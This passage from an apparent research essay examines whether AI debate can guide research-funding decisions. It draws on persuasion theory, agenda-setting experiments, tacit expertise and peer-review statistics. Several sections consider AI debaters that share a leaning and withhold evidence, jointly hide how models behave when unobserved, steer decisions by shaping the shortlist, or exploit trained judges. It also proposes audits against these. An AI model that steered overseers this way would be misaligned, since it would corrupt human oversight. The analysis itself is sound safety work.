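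*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds an opponent who wants the opposite. After the result favouring A, the debater for B can propose a test that reveals which agenda is better. Half the time it will be B, and the overseer will switch. Otherwise she funds A, as she would have anyway. The debater for B therefore gains from the test, and the debater for A can't take the information back. The only stable outcome is full disclosure, so A wins only when it is better, which is 30 per cent of the time.

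Milgrom and Roberts (1986) concluded in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that when a decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition between interested parties does not generally bring out all the relevant information, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is encouraging for debate, which is zero-sum.

The model in which the opponent forces full disclosure has four main assumptions:

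- Each debater can run any test, at no cost.
- Each can make its test depend on the same chance events as the opponent's test.
- Neither starts with private information that its choice of test might reveal.
- The overseer is perfectly rational and can take in everything she receives at no cost.

The second assumption can be relaxed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that opponents with strictly opposed interests usually disclose everything even if their tests are independent. The first assumption matters more for research, because large experiments are expensive and no test available today can show which agenda will prove better in two years. Full disclosure could therefore give the overseer at most all the existing evidence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends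 on what information each side can provide.

The last assumption also rules out one debater drowning out the other with useless messages. Real overseers have limited time, and the experiments on AI persuasion suggest that a large volume of claims can influence people whether or not the claims are accurate.

### Debaters with a shared leaning

Disclosure also depends on the debaters wanting different things. Suppose a laboratory tells two copies of one model to argue for A and B, but both copies prefer A. After the favourable pilot study, the copy arguing for B has no reason to propose the better test, because the result might stop the overseer from funding A. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, an outcome is stable if no debater could gain by adding information, so the overseer can again end up funding A 60 per cent of the time. Full disclosure is also stable, since neither copy can undo it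 alone, but both would prefer to avoid it.

Copies of a model could steer overseers toward one agenda without conspiring. If the model has read little about honesty training, or thinks of better arguments for interpretability, its case for honesty training will be weaker even when it tries its hardest. Copies probably share such leanings, as the crowding among Wen and colleagues' agents suggests. Debaters from different companies may share them too, depending on how closely their models agree about research directions. Training on debate would give debaters opposed interests only if the reward for winning outweighed the model's earlier preferences.

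Even debaters who really disagree about A and B may share an interest in keeping some information hidden. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine a trial in which the prosecutor and the defence want opposite verdicts, but neither wants a terrorist organisation to learn how the CIA obtained the defendant's confession. Two AI debaters might similarly prefer that people not learn how models behave when nobody is watching. In a model where such a shared interest affects disclosure at weights between 4 and 25, debaters who both gave it a weight of 16 could leave the overseer either 25 or 75 per cent sure that A is better and reveal nothing more. If she was 30 per cent sure at the start, she would fund A a tenth of the time and be right in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent if she had ignored both debaters.

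In another of their examples, two firms advertise competing products. In equilibrium, the customer learns whether the second firm's product is the only good one. If it isn't, she may never learn whether both products are good or both are bad, because each firm would like her to believe that both are good. Debaters for A and B might likewise expose every difference between the agendas but never mention that neither is worth funding, since a debater rewarded only for beating its opponent has no reason to mention it.

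### Control over the options

A debate between A and B also can't lead the overseer to choose a third research agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) studied how the way a group arranges its choices affects its decision. They belonged to a large flying club that had to vote on which aircraft to keep, and they could shape the agenda for the vote. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Their experiments indicated that the club's decision was not an accident. They concluded that a person can sometimes control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not know how wide a range of circumstances this covers.

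A research board could have the same problem. Suppose its three members rank agendas A and B alongside agenda C, which would develop ways to monitor models while they work.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the board debates B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. The option left out of the first debate always wins this way, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner without changing anyone's mind.

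Discussion may weaken an agenda-setter's power. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) notes that earlier experiments clearly established this power only where committee members could barely talk to one another. AI judges who read the debates separately and then vote would have similarly little communication. People may also tolerate an agenda-setter who abuses the role. In a laboratory experiment reported in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs ordered the proposals in their own favour. Other members punished them only weakly, because the chairs more often returned the support they received.

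A single overseer with consistent preferences would not cycle among options like the board, but her choice still depends on whoever writes the shortlist. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) points out that groups often narrow their options informally before formal procedures begin. If a model writes a thousand proposals and selects two for debate, it has already made most of the decision. It could keep agenda C from being funded by leaving it off the shortlist, without arguing against it.

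### Safeguards

None of these experiments tested whether AI debaters steered a real research budget, so the evidence for possible safeguards comes from theory and from other kinds of decisions.

Varied judges should help when their errors differ, as results from Carro and colleagues' mixed panels of AI models tentatively suggest. But variety doesn't remove a weakness that all the judges share. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups and found AI significantly more persuasive than people in 45 of them. A panel of people from varied backgrounds might therefore still favour whichever debater makes the most claims.

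The theoretical case for independently trained debaters is stronger. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, if two debaters secretly favour A, adding one who truly favours B is enough to force full disclosure. A laboratory would not need every debater to be independent, but it would need to know that at least one truly favoured B. Buying a model from another company doesn't guarantee this, since companies train their models on much of the same text. More directly, the laboratory could ask each candidate model which agenda it prefers before assigning sides, and give B to one that favours it, though this would work only if the models answered honestly.

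People can also keep control of the options by writing part of the shortlist themselves, comparing every pair of options so that the order matters less, and always including the option of funding neither agenda, with a debater assigned to defend it. This addresses the problem that Plott and Levine described, but it limits the laboratory to what people can think of. A reasonable compromise would be to let several unrelated models add proposals and have people decide which ones go forward.

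An audit of past verdicts could detect drift towards one agenda, but only slowly. If judges should be choosing A half the time and steering has raised this to 58.6 per cent, an auditor would need about 263 close decisions to detect the change by the same statistical standard as before. At ten a year, that would take about 26 years. Even then, A might just have been the better choice more often.

It would be quicker to rerun old debates with one thing changed, as Liu and colleagues did with their detective stories. An auditor could restate both cases at equal length in the same plain style, swap the speaking order, and give the original and altered versions to new judges. If the verdicts consistently differ, presentation was affecting them. This test doesn't need a known answer, which makes it unusually suitable for research decisions. With AI judges, a laboratory could run hundreds of these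 tests in a day, but it would still have to repeat some of them with human judges, who may respond to different techniques.

The auditor could also test the choice of evidence by having an unrelated model search for relevant studies that neither debater mentioned and seeing whether they change the verdict. To test the shortlist, the auditor could put a rejected proposal back on it and rerun the comparison. The laboratory would have to keep every proposal its models write, and the auditor still couldn't recover an idea that a model chose not to write down.

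## Whether research taste can be put into words

Some knowledge relevant to a research decision never reaches a debate because the people who have it can't explain it. A research director may feel sure that agenda A will fail but be unable to say why. Debaters can use only what somebody has put into words, so a debate will miss whatever part of her judgement she can't explain.

### What scientists know and cannot say

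Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought that science depends at every stage on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gives the example of riding a bicycle, which he can do without being able to explain how he keeps his balance. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he argues that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that no firm rules exist for verifying or refuting the answer. A laboratory setting its budget also needs what Polanyi called "strategic intuition", which a commentator quoted by Mars Hill Audio describes as the ability to assess whether a possible discovery is important enough to justify the resources it would take.

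Riding a bicycle is a weaker analogy for research taste than it seems. A cyclist can't explain how she balances, but nobody needs her to, because anyone can see whether she falls off. A bad research agenda may take years to fail, and until then an overseer has to rely heavily on explanations to judge it.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn raised a different difficulty in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). He listed five criteria that scientists share when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). But the criteria are imprecise and often conflict. For example, the oxygen theory of combustion explained how weights change in chemical reactions, while the rival phlogiston theory explained why metals are more alike than the ores they come from. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so a chemist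 had to decide which area mattered more.

The choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's was no easier. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day required a stationary earth. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the planets' general behaviour, but the calculations took about as much work in either system. A judge who applied these criteria in Copernicus's lifetime could reasonably have advised against working on his theory.

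In Kuhn's cases, scientists can state all the considerations and still disagree. Suppose two research directors give agendas A and B identical grades out of 10. A gets 3 for early results and 9 for fruitfulness, and B gets 7 and 6. If fruitfulness has weight w and early results have weight 1 − w, A scores 3 + 6w and B scores 7 − w, so A wins if w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A director who sets w at 0.5 chooses B, and one who sets it at 0.65 chooses A. A debate could usefully show them that they disagree because of this weight, but it might not settle which weight is right.

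Criteria can be hard to combine even when people agree on them. *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* (Marcoci and Nguyen, 2017) explains how the philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to Kuhn's problem. If each criterion only ranks the theories, no method that meets certain desirable conditions can combine those rankings into an overall one. The research board whose preferences among agendas A, B and C ran in a circle would have the same problem if its three members were three criteria. Marcoci and Nguyen reply that the problem disappears once the subjective elements in Kuhn's account are taken seriously. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) instead has scientists grade each theory on each criterion, which provides more information than a ranking. A laboratory could likewise ask its experts to grade each agenda on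 each criterion, not just rank them.

### Teaching taste and replacing it with rules

People who train researchers act as though they can pass on at least some of their taste. In one of Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*, a student lists ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss any they still disagree about after reflection. In another, the student looks for a neighbouring school of research with different taste and tries to state the strongest version of its view. *Two rules for good research taste* calls taste deeply personal but offers explicit advice, such as not to be drawn in by methods with attractive equations.

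None of this shows how much of taste a mentor can explain. In Olah's first exercise, the student can learn a lot from the ratings even if the mentor's reasons are poor. The mentor's taste may also be wrong. Olah quotes the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who says most of his errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and most of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and failed.

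Stronger support for explicit judgement comes from psychology. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on matters such as how patients would respond to treatment. The formulas did at least as well in almost every study. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, analysed 136 studies and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent.

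All these studies had outcomes to predict, and research agendas seldom produce outcomes in time. But a formula can be useful without being fitted to outcomes. Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that adding up the relevant factors with equal weights often beats expert judgement, if one knows which factors matter and in which direction. With equal weights, the laboratory above would choose agenda B by 6.5 to 6. However, an expert would still have to supply the grades, and she might rely on the same intuition the formula was meant to replace.

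Meehl also allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Facts like this are easy to state but easily left out of a formula, so a laboratory could score its agendas by formula and use debate to look for exceptions.

### What giving reasons does to a judgement

Putting a judgement into words can also make it worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who gave no reasons correlated 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that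 people mention whatever is easy to put into words and then adjust their preference to match.

Memory for faces shows a similar effect, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people who described a bank robber's face after watching a video were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment across many laboratories in a *Registered Replication Report* and confirmed the effect, though its size depended heavily on timing. The drop was only 4 points when people described the face straight after the video, but 16 points when they described it 20 minutes later.

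The findings on jams and faces may not carry over to research agendas. People rarely need words to recognise a face, whereas a researcher spends years learning to describe her subject. The expert tasters also had such a vocabulary, and had scored the jams on characteristics such as sweetness. In a small study by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996), describing a wine made untrained wine drinkers worse at recognising it later, but did not have this effect on trained experts. If this pattern holds for research, explaining a choice would do the most harm to people who can judge better than they can describe, perhaps including researchers in a field too new to have settled terms.

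The people in these experiments were also explaining their own preferences. In a debate, the debaters supply the reasons, so the risk is greater when a laboratory asks the judge to justify her verdict. As a simple precaution, the laboratory could record her opinion, without reasons, before the debate begins. If she later changes her mind, the overseer can at least ask which argument changed it.

### Experts who rate arguments

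Debate does not require experts to explain all of their taste if they can reliably recognise a good argument. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) tested this on "conceptual questions", which people can make progress on by arguing even though they have no accessible ground truth or accepted method of resolution. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Language models wrote about half of them. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people rated some.

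The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Centrality measures how much the text's argument would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much the critique should reduce a convinced reader's confidence. Suppose the text argues that a conclusion is 75 per cent likely because either of two independent claims, each 50 per cent likely, would establish it. Refuting one claim lowers the conclusion's probability to 50 per cent, so an attack on that claim has a centrality of about a third. A judge could use the same scale to tell a fatal objection to agenda A from a minor one.

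One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what she believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the same experts gave it between 0.95 and 1.

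To see how far experts agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, under instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained afterwards. On a measure where 0 means perfect agreement, the raters were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the final average before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 after it. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.169.

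After the discussion, raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right. This is encouraging for debate, because it suggests a supporter of agenda A could recognise a good objection to A. But it is a single case, the raters were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. They also found scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to determine than scores near 0 or 1. In a close choice between two well-argued agendas, most serious objections would probably fall in that middle range.

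### A judge that learns from ratings alone

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 post, describes a language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, trained on these ratings. The experts had left few written comments, so the model learned from their scores without the reasons behind them, in effect doing Olah's first exercise without the discussion. It gives its rating without writing out any reasoning first.

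Training helped on all five train-test splits and closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model scored 29 per cent of them at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none of them that high. For 42 human-written critiques rated equally low by the expert, the share fell from 10 per cent to zero.

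The trained model ranked critiques of the same text in an order closer to the expert's. This is better evidence of improvement than the absence of top scores, because a judge that marked everything down would also give none. The 29 per cent figure may exaggerate the original problem, because Cooper and colleagues had used other AI judges to help select model-written critiques, which partly favoured critiques that such judges overrate. The improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded, so the model had not simply memorised phrases, but it may still rely on subtler cues.

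So a model can learn some of an expert's judgement without anyone putting it into words. The laboratory then has a judge whose verdicts, like the director's hunch about agenda A, come without reasons. The laboratory can test this judge on far more cases than any person could rate, but only by comparing its verdicts with experts' opinions.

How much we can learn from such a test depends on how good the experts are. Suppose an expert's ratings correlate 0.5 with the true quality of the arguments, and a judge's ratings correlate 0.9 with the expert's. The judge's correlation with the truth could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. If the judge's ratings differ from the expert's only by random noise, the correlation is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. It would be lower if the judge had mostly learned the expert's prejudices, and higher if it had learned her insight without her careless mistakes.

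The higher figures are plausible. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses of 29 clinicians. The formulas, which apply the same rule every time, were slightly more accurate than most of the clinicians they imitated. Cooper's ratings also contained slips. Her first scores in the 52-critique test were 0.123 from the group's final average, and double-checking them reduced the difference to 0.077 before any discussion. But removing slips doesn't correct a mistaken belief that all the raters share.

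Comparing a judge with an expert can therefore help detect whether it falls for empty criticism, but agreement is weak evidence that the judge can choose a research agenda. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the experts came from rival camps. A laboratory could have supporters of A and supporters of B rate the same objections, then test its judge on the objections that both camps rated alike. A judge that passed this test might still become unreliable if debaters were trained against it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that such judge hacking will be a major challenge.

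### Hunches with a record

Under the rubric used by Cooper and colleagues, an appeal to authority does not make a critique stronger. This makes sense for philosophy, where readers can weigh the argument themselves. But in predicting whether honesty training will carry over to tasks that nobody can check, an experienced researcher's bad feeling is evidence if such feelings have been right before. A judge trained on the existing ratings might learn to ignore such evidence.

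A laboratory could let a debater cite the researcher's hunch as evidence, together with the record of her past hunches. Suppose she wrote down her feelings about 40 earlier projects before they started, and had a bad feeling about 14 of the 20 that failed and 6 of the 20 that succeeded. A bad feeling is then about 2.3 times as likely before a failure as before a success. If the judge thought that agenda B had a 60 per cent chance of success, the researcher's bad feeling should lower this to about 39 per cent.

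The opponent can attack this evidence without knowing where the feeling came from. Forty projects are a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 4.8, which would put agenda B's chance from 57 down to 24 per cent. The earlier projects may also have been short experiments with quick results, whereas agenda B will take years. Intuition becomes reliable through practice with good feedback, so a record on short projects may be weak evidence of good judgement about long ones.

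A debater could also look for an expert whose hunch supports its side. If 20 researchers each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one got eight or more right would be about two in three. The laboratory should therefore collect every researcher's hunch before the debate and show the judge all of them, along with each researcher's track record.

Few researchers keep such records, but Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, did. *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (Carlini, 2024) lists his ideas with comments made in hindsight. He had pursued only about one in five, and got nearly ten papers out of the list. In 2017 he considered a paper on planting hidden backdoors in neural networks and decided it wouldn't be interesting, but other researchers published the idea later that year. He reports that he made this kind of mistake fairly often.

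Carlini's file would still be hard to use in a debate. It contains no probabilities, and he graded the ideas himself. He also wrote down only ideas he thought were good at the time, so the file can't show how often he was right to dismiss one. A debater could cite a researcher's bad feeling about agenda B only if the researcher had also recorded her doubts about earlier projects before anyone knew how those projects would turn out.

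## How well expert reviewers predict the impact of research

Few researchers record their hunches, but funding agencies and conferences have recorded expert judgements for decades. In peer review, researchers read a colleague's proposal or paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, often discuss it with other reviewers, and score it. These reviews are the longest record we have of experts judging research by argument. Analysts can compare the scores with later outcomes, mostly citation counts, which are a flawed measure of value but are available for thousands of projects.

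### Grant scores and later citations

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score grant applications. The agency turns each score into a percentile, where lower is better, and funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the percentiles of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers that followed. When a percentile was about 10 points worse (one standard deviation), the grant's papers received 19 per cent fewer citations. To check whether reviewers were simply rewarding famous applicants, Li and Agha adjusted for field, year, institution and the applicant's earlier papers and grants. The difference was still 15 per cent, which suggests that the panels learned something from the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

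Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the percentile explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in output. A random grant from the more-cited half has a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half about 54 per cent of the time. Grants at percentile 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but 17 per cent of those at percentile 0, the best possible score, earned none.

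The two findings are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, so a 15 per cent difference is about 43 citations, and the standard deviation between grants was 574. An agency that awards thousands of grants benefits from a small average advantage. A laboratory choosing once between agendas A and B would gain little from a judge who is right 54 per cent of the time. By the same statistical standard as before, the laboratory would need about 1,220 decisions to tell this judge from a coin flip. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could just identify the top 20 per cent of applications, and the agency could then choose among them at random or by its own priorities.

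### What the unfunded applications would have shown

These figures may understate how well reviewers predict success. An agency never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done, so the figures cover only applicants with high scores. This weakens the correlation between scores and success, which statisticians call range restriction. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it predicts little among professional players because nearly all of them are tall.

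Suppose that scores have a correlation of R with later success among all applicants, and that the standard deviation of scores among funded applicants is a fraction u of the standard deviation among all of them. If funding depends only on the score, and success follows the score along a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation among funded applicants is

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

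With R = 0.5 and u = 0.4, this gives 0.2 / √0.79, or about 0.22. Reviewers who explain 25 per cent of the variation in success among all applicants would then seem to explain only 5 per cent.

The formula also works in reverse. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 28.9, compared with about 5.6 in their sample, so u is about 0.19 and R is about 0.4. The scores could therefore be nearly useless for ranking the top fifth of applications but moderately good at ranking all of them. This assumes that the linear relationship also holds for unfunded applications, and Li and Agha's results cast some doubt on that. In their data, the number of extremely highly cited papers fell steeply as scores worsened near the top, but barely changed between the 20th and 30th percentiles.

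Range restriction is a good defence of reviewers, but it doesn't help the laboratory much, because somebody has already dropped the weak proposals by the time agendas A and B reach a debate. The judge has to choose within the narrow range of quality where reviewers' scores predict little.

### Two committees for the same paper

Agreement between reviewers can be measured without knowing a paper's later impact. In 2014, the chairs of the NeurIPS conference had two independent committees review the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions. The chairs' later account, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

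The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, after growing to more than five times its earlier size. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of 882 papers. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 per cent. Again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

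The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two committees disagreed. Even if every member of a laboratory's panel prefers agenda A, a second panel might prefer agenda B.

A second committee would have reversed 51 per cent of acceptances and 15 per cent of rejections. The lower figure for rejections doesn't show that reviewers recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones, because the conference rejects most papers and two committees choosing at random would also mostly agree on rejections. Random choice would have reversed 77 per cent of acceptances and 23 per cent of rejections, so both actual rates were about a third lower than chance.

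The same caution applies to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. In that study, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. If few scores were good enough for funding, chance alone would produce much of that gap. We would need data on how the research turned out to tell whether reviewers are better at rejecting weak work than at picking strong work.

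### What happened to accepted and rejected papers

Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

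Range restriction could account for part of this difference, because the accepted papers' scores fall in a narrower band. If scores follow a bell curve and the top quarter of papers get in, a relationship that produces a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers should produce about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is only about two standard errors lower. This is some evidence that reviewers lose their ability to tell papers apart near the top, but it is weaker than it appears from the two correlations alone.

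There is better evidence that rejection predicts lower impact. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected manuscripts received 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed papers that a journal of social simulation had rejected. Those that other journals published averaged 14 citations, compared with 34 for the journal's own articles.

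But reviewers also reject some outstanding work. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted. Such a mistake by a conference does little harm, because researchers can submit the paper elsewhere. A research agenda that a laboratory rejects may have no other source of compute.

NeurIPS reviewers also answered a question about each paper's potential impact. Among accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, while their confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. A judge's confidence after a debate might likewise reflect how clearly the debaters described an agenda.

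### Why reviewers disagree

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of the same 25 applications. It found no agreement about quality, and the outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a member of the team as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers could therefore find the same three flaws in a research agenda and still disagree about whether to fund it.

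The largest recent study has a similar result. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, at 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging helps, and the Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

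kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reviews at the largest of the four funders have a reliability of 0.23, so it takes 11 of them to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Most funders cannot afford that many.

Replacing unusually harsh or lenient reviewers would hardly reduce disagreement, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in it. Most of the variation depended on the application, or on how individual reviewers responded to it. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than the others. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or may receive the most complex applications. When NeurIPS asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, even they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

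*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of a European Union grant programme, but agreement does not show that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They add that if some mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for different committees to make different mistakes, so that no type of paper is always rejected. This is another reason not to have a single AI model judge every debate.

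### What discussion does to scores

Panel meetings, where reviewers defend their scores to one another, are the part of peer review closest to debate. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four panels that drew on the same pool of 25 cancer-research applications. Three reviewers scored each application before the meeting. The panel then discussed each application in the better-scoring half for about 15 minutes. After each discussion, the three reviewers scored the application again and the other members added their own scores.

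Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Within panels, alpha rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 after it. Between panels, it fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Discussion brought the scores within each panel closer together, but different panels settled on different scores.

One application began with an average of 3 in two of the panels, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. In the first panel, the application's three reviewers had announced final scores of 4 when the chair said that the concerns were serious and that "four is a very high score". All three then changed their scores to 5. The second panel stayed at 3. The chair's remark was about what a 4 should mean and added no new information about the science.

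The fall in agreement between panels may partly reflect range restriction, since only the better applications received final scores. A fairer comparison uses the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. For these, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points after discussion, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). This is modest evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels, and there is no evidence that it reduces it.

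Two other experiments found little benefit from discussion. In 2012, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. According to Pier and colleagues, discussion did not make the reviewers' scores more reliable. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors could also reply to reviewers, which makes the process more like a debate. The correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers was 0.575 before the replies and discussion, and 0.586 afterwards.

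None of these experiments tested whether scores given before or after discussion better predicted how the research turned out. But if discussion had brought scores much closer to the real merit of the work, independent panels should also have moved closer to one another. They hardly did, so any gain in accuracy was probably small. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that panel members may agree more after discussion because they defer to authority or anchor on the first score they hear.

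Reviewers surveyed in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) were more positive about discussion. They generally thought it clarified differing opinions, though some complained of uneven focus and limited participation. An overseer who finds a debate helpful could be making the same mistake as a panel whose members have come to agree without judging the research any better.

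### How a debate would differ from a panel

In a panel, the people who argue also vote, and they hear one another's scores. AI debaters have no vote and no reason to agree, and each judge can decide without knowing what the others think, so a chair's remark could not move three votes at once. A laboratory would lose this advantage if its judges met to agree on a verdict. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges did not become more accurate when they discussed a debate afterward.

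A debate between agendas A and B also compares them directly, so the judge doesn't have to decide what deserves a score of 4. She still has to decide how much each weakness matters, and the NIH reviewers disagreed about that. Debaters could give her a fuller list of weaknesses, which would probably help her most in rejecting weak proposals, something reviewers already do fairly well. It might help her much less in choosing between two strong ones.

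AI debates are easy to repeat, so a laboratory could run its own version of the NeurIPS experiment. It could have AIs debate 200 pairs of proposals twice, with new debaters and judges each time, and record the judges' opinions before and after each debate. If the judges' opinions agree more across the two runs after the debates than before, the debates have conveyed something that does not depend on which debaters and judges took part.

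The agreement rate also limits how accurate the judges can be. If one proposal in each pair is better, the two runs make their mistakes independently, and each verdict is right with probability p, then the two verdicts on a pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 60 per cent agreement, p is at most about 0.72, and the same limit applies to average accuracy if some pairs are harder than others. The agreement rate doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because the judges may share a mistake.

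## Whether judging by argument favours safe, short-term research

Random mistakes about research partly cancel out over many decisions, but a consistent bias does not. Many scientists believe that peer review is consistently biased towards cautious projects that will produce results soon. If this bias arises because people judge research by arguing about it, AI debate may have the same bias, and AI systems that propose research could learn to propose the kind of projects it favours.

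### Why a cautious plan is easier to defend

Suppose the laboratory is also considering agenda D, a theoretical project on what would count as evidence that a model is honest when nobody can check its answers. It has no benchmark, may need four years to produce anything useful and will probably fail. Agenda B, which trains models to be honest, already has a pilot study showing less deception.

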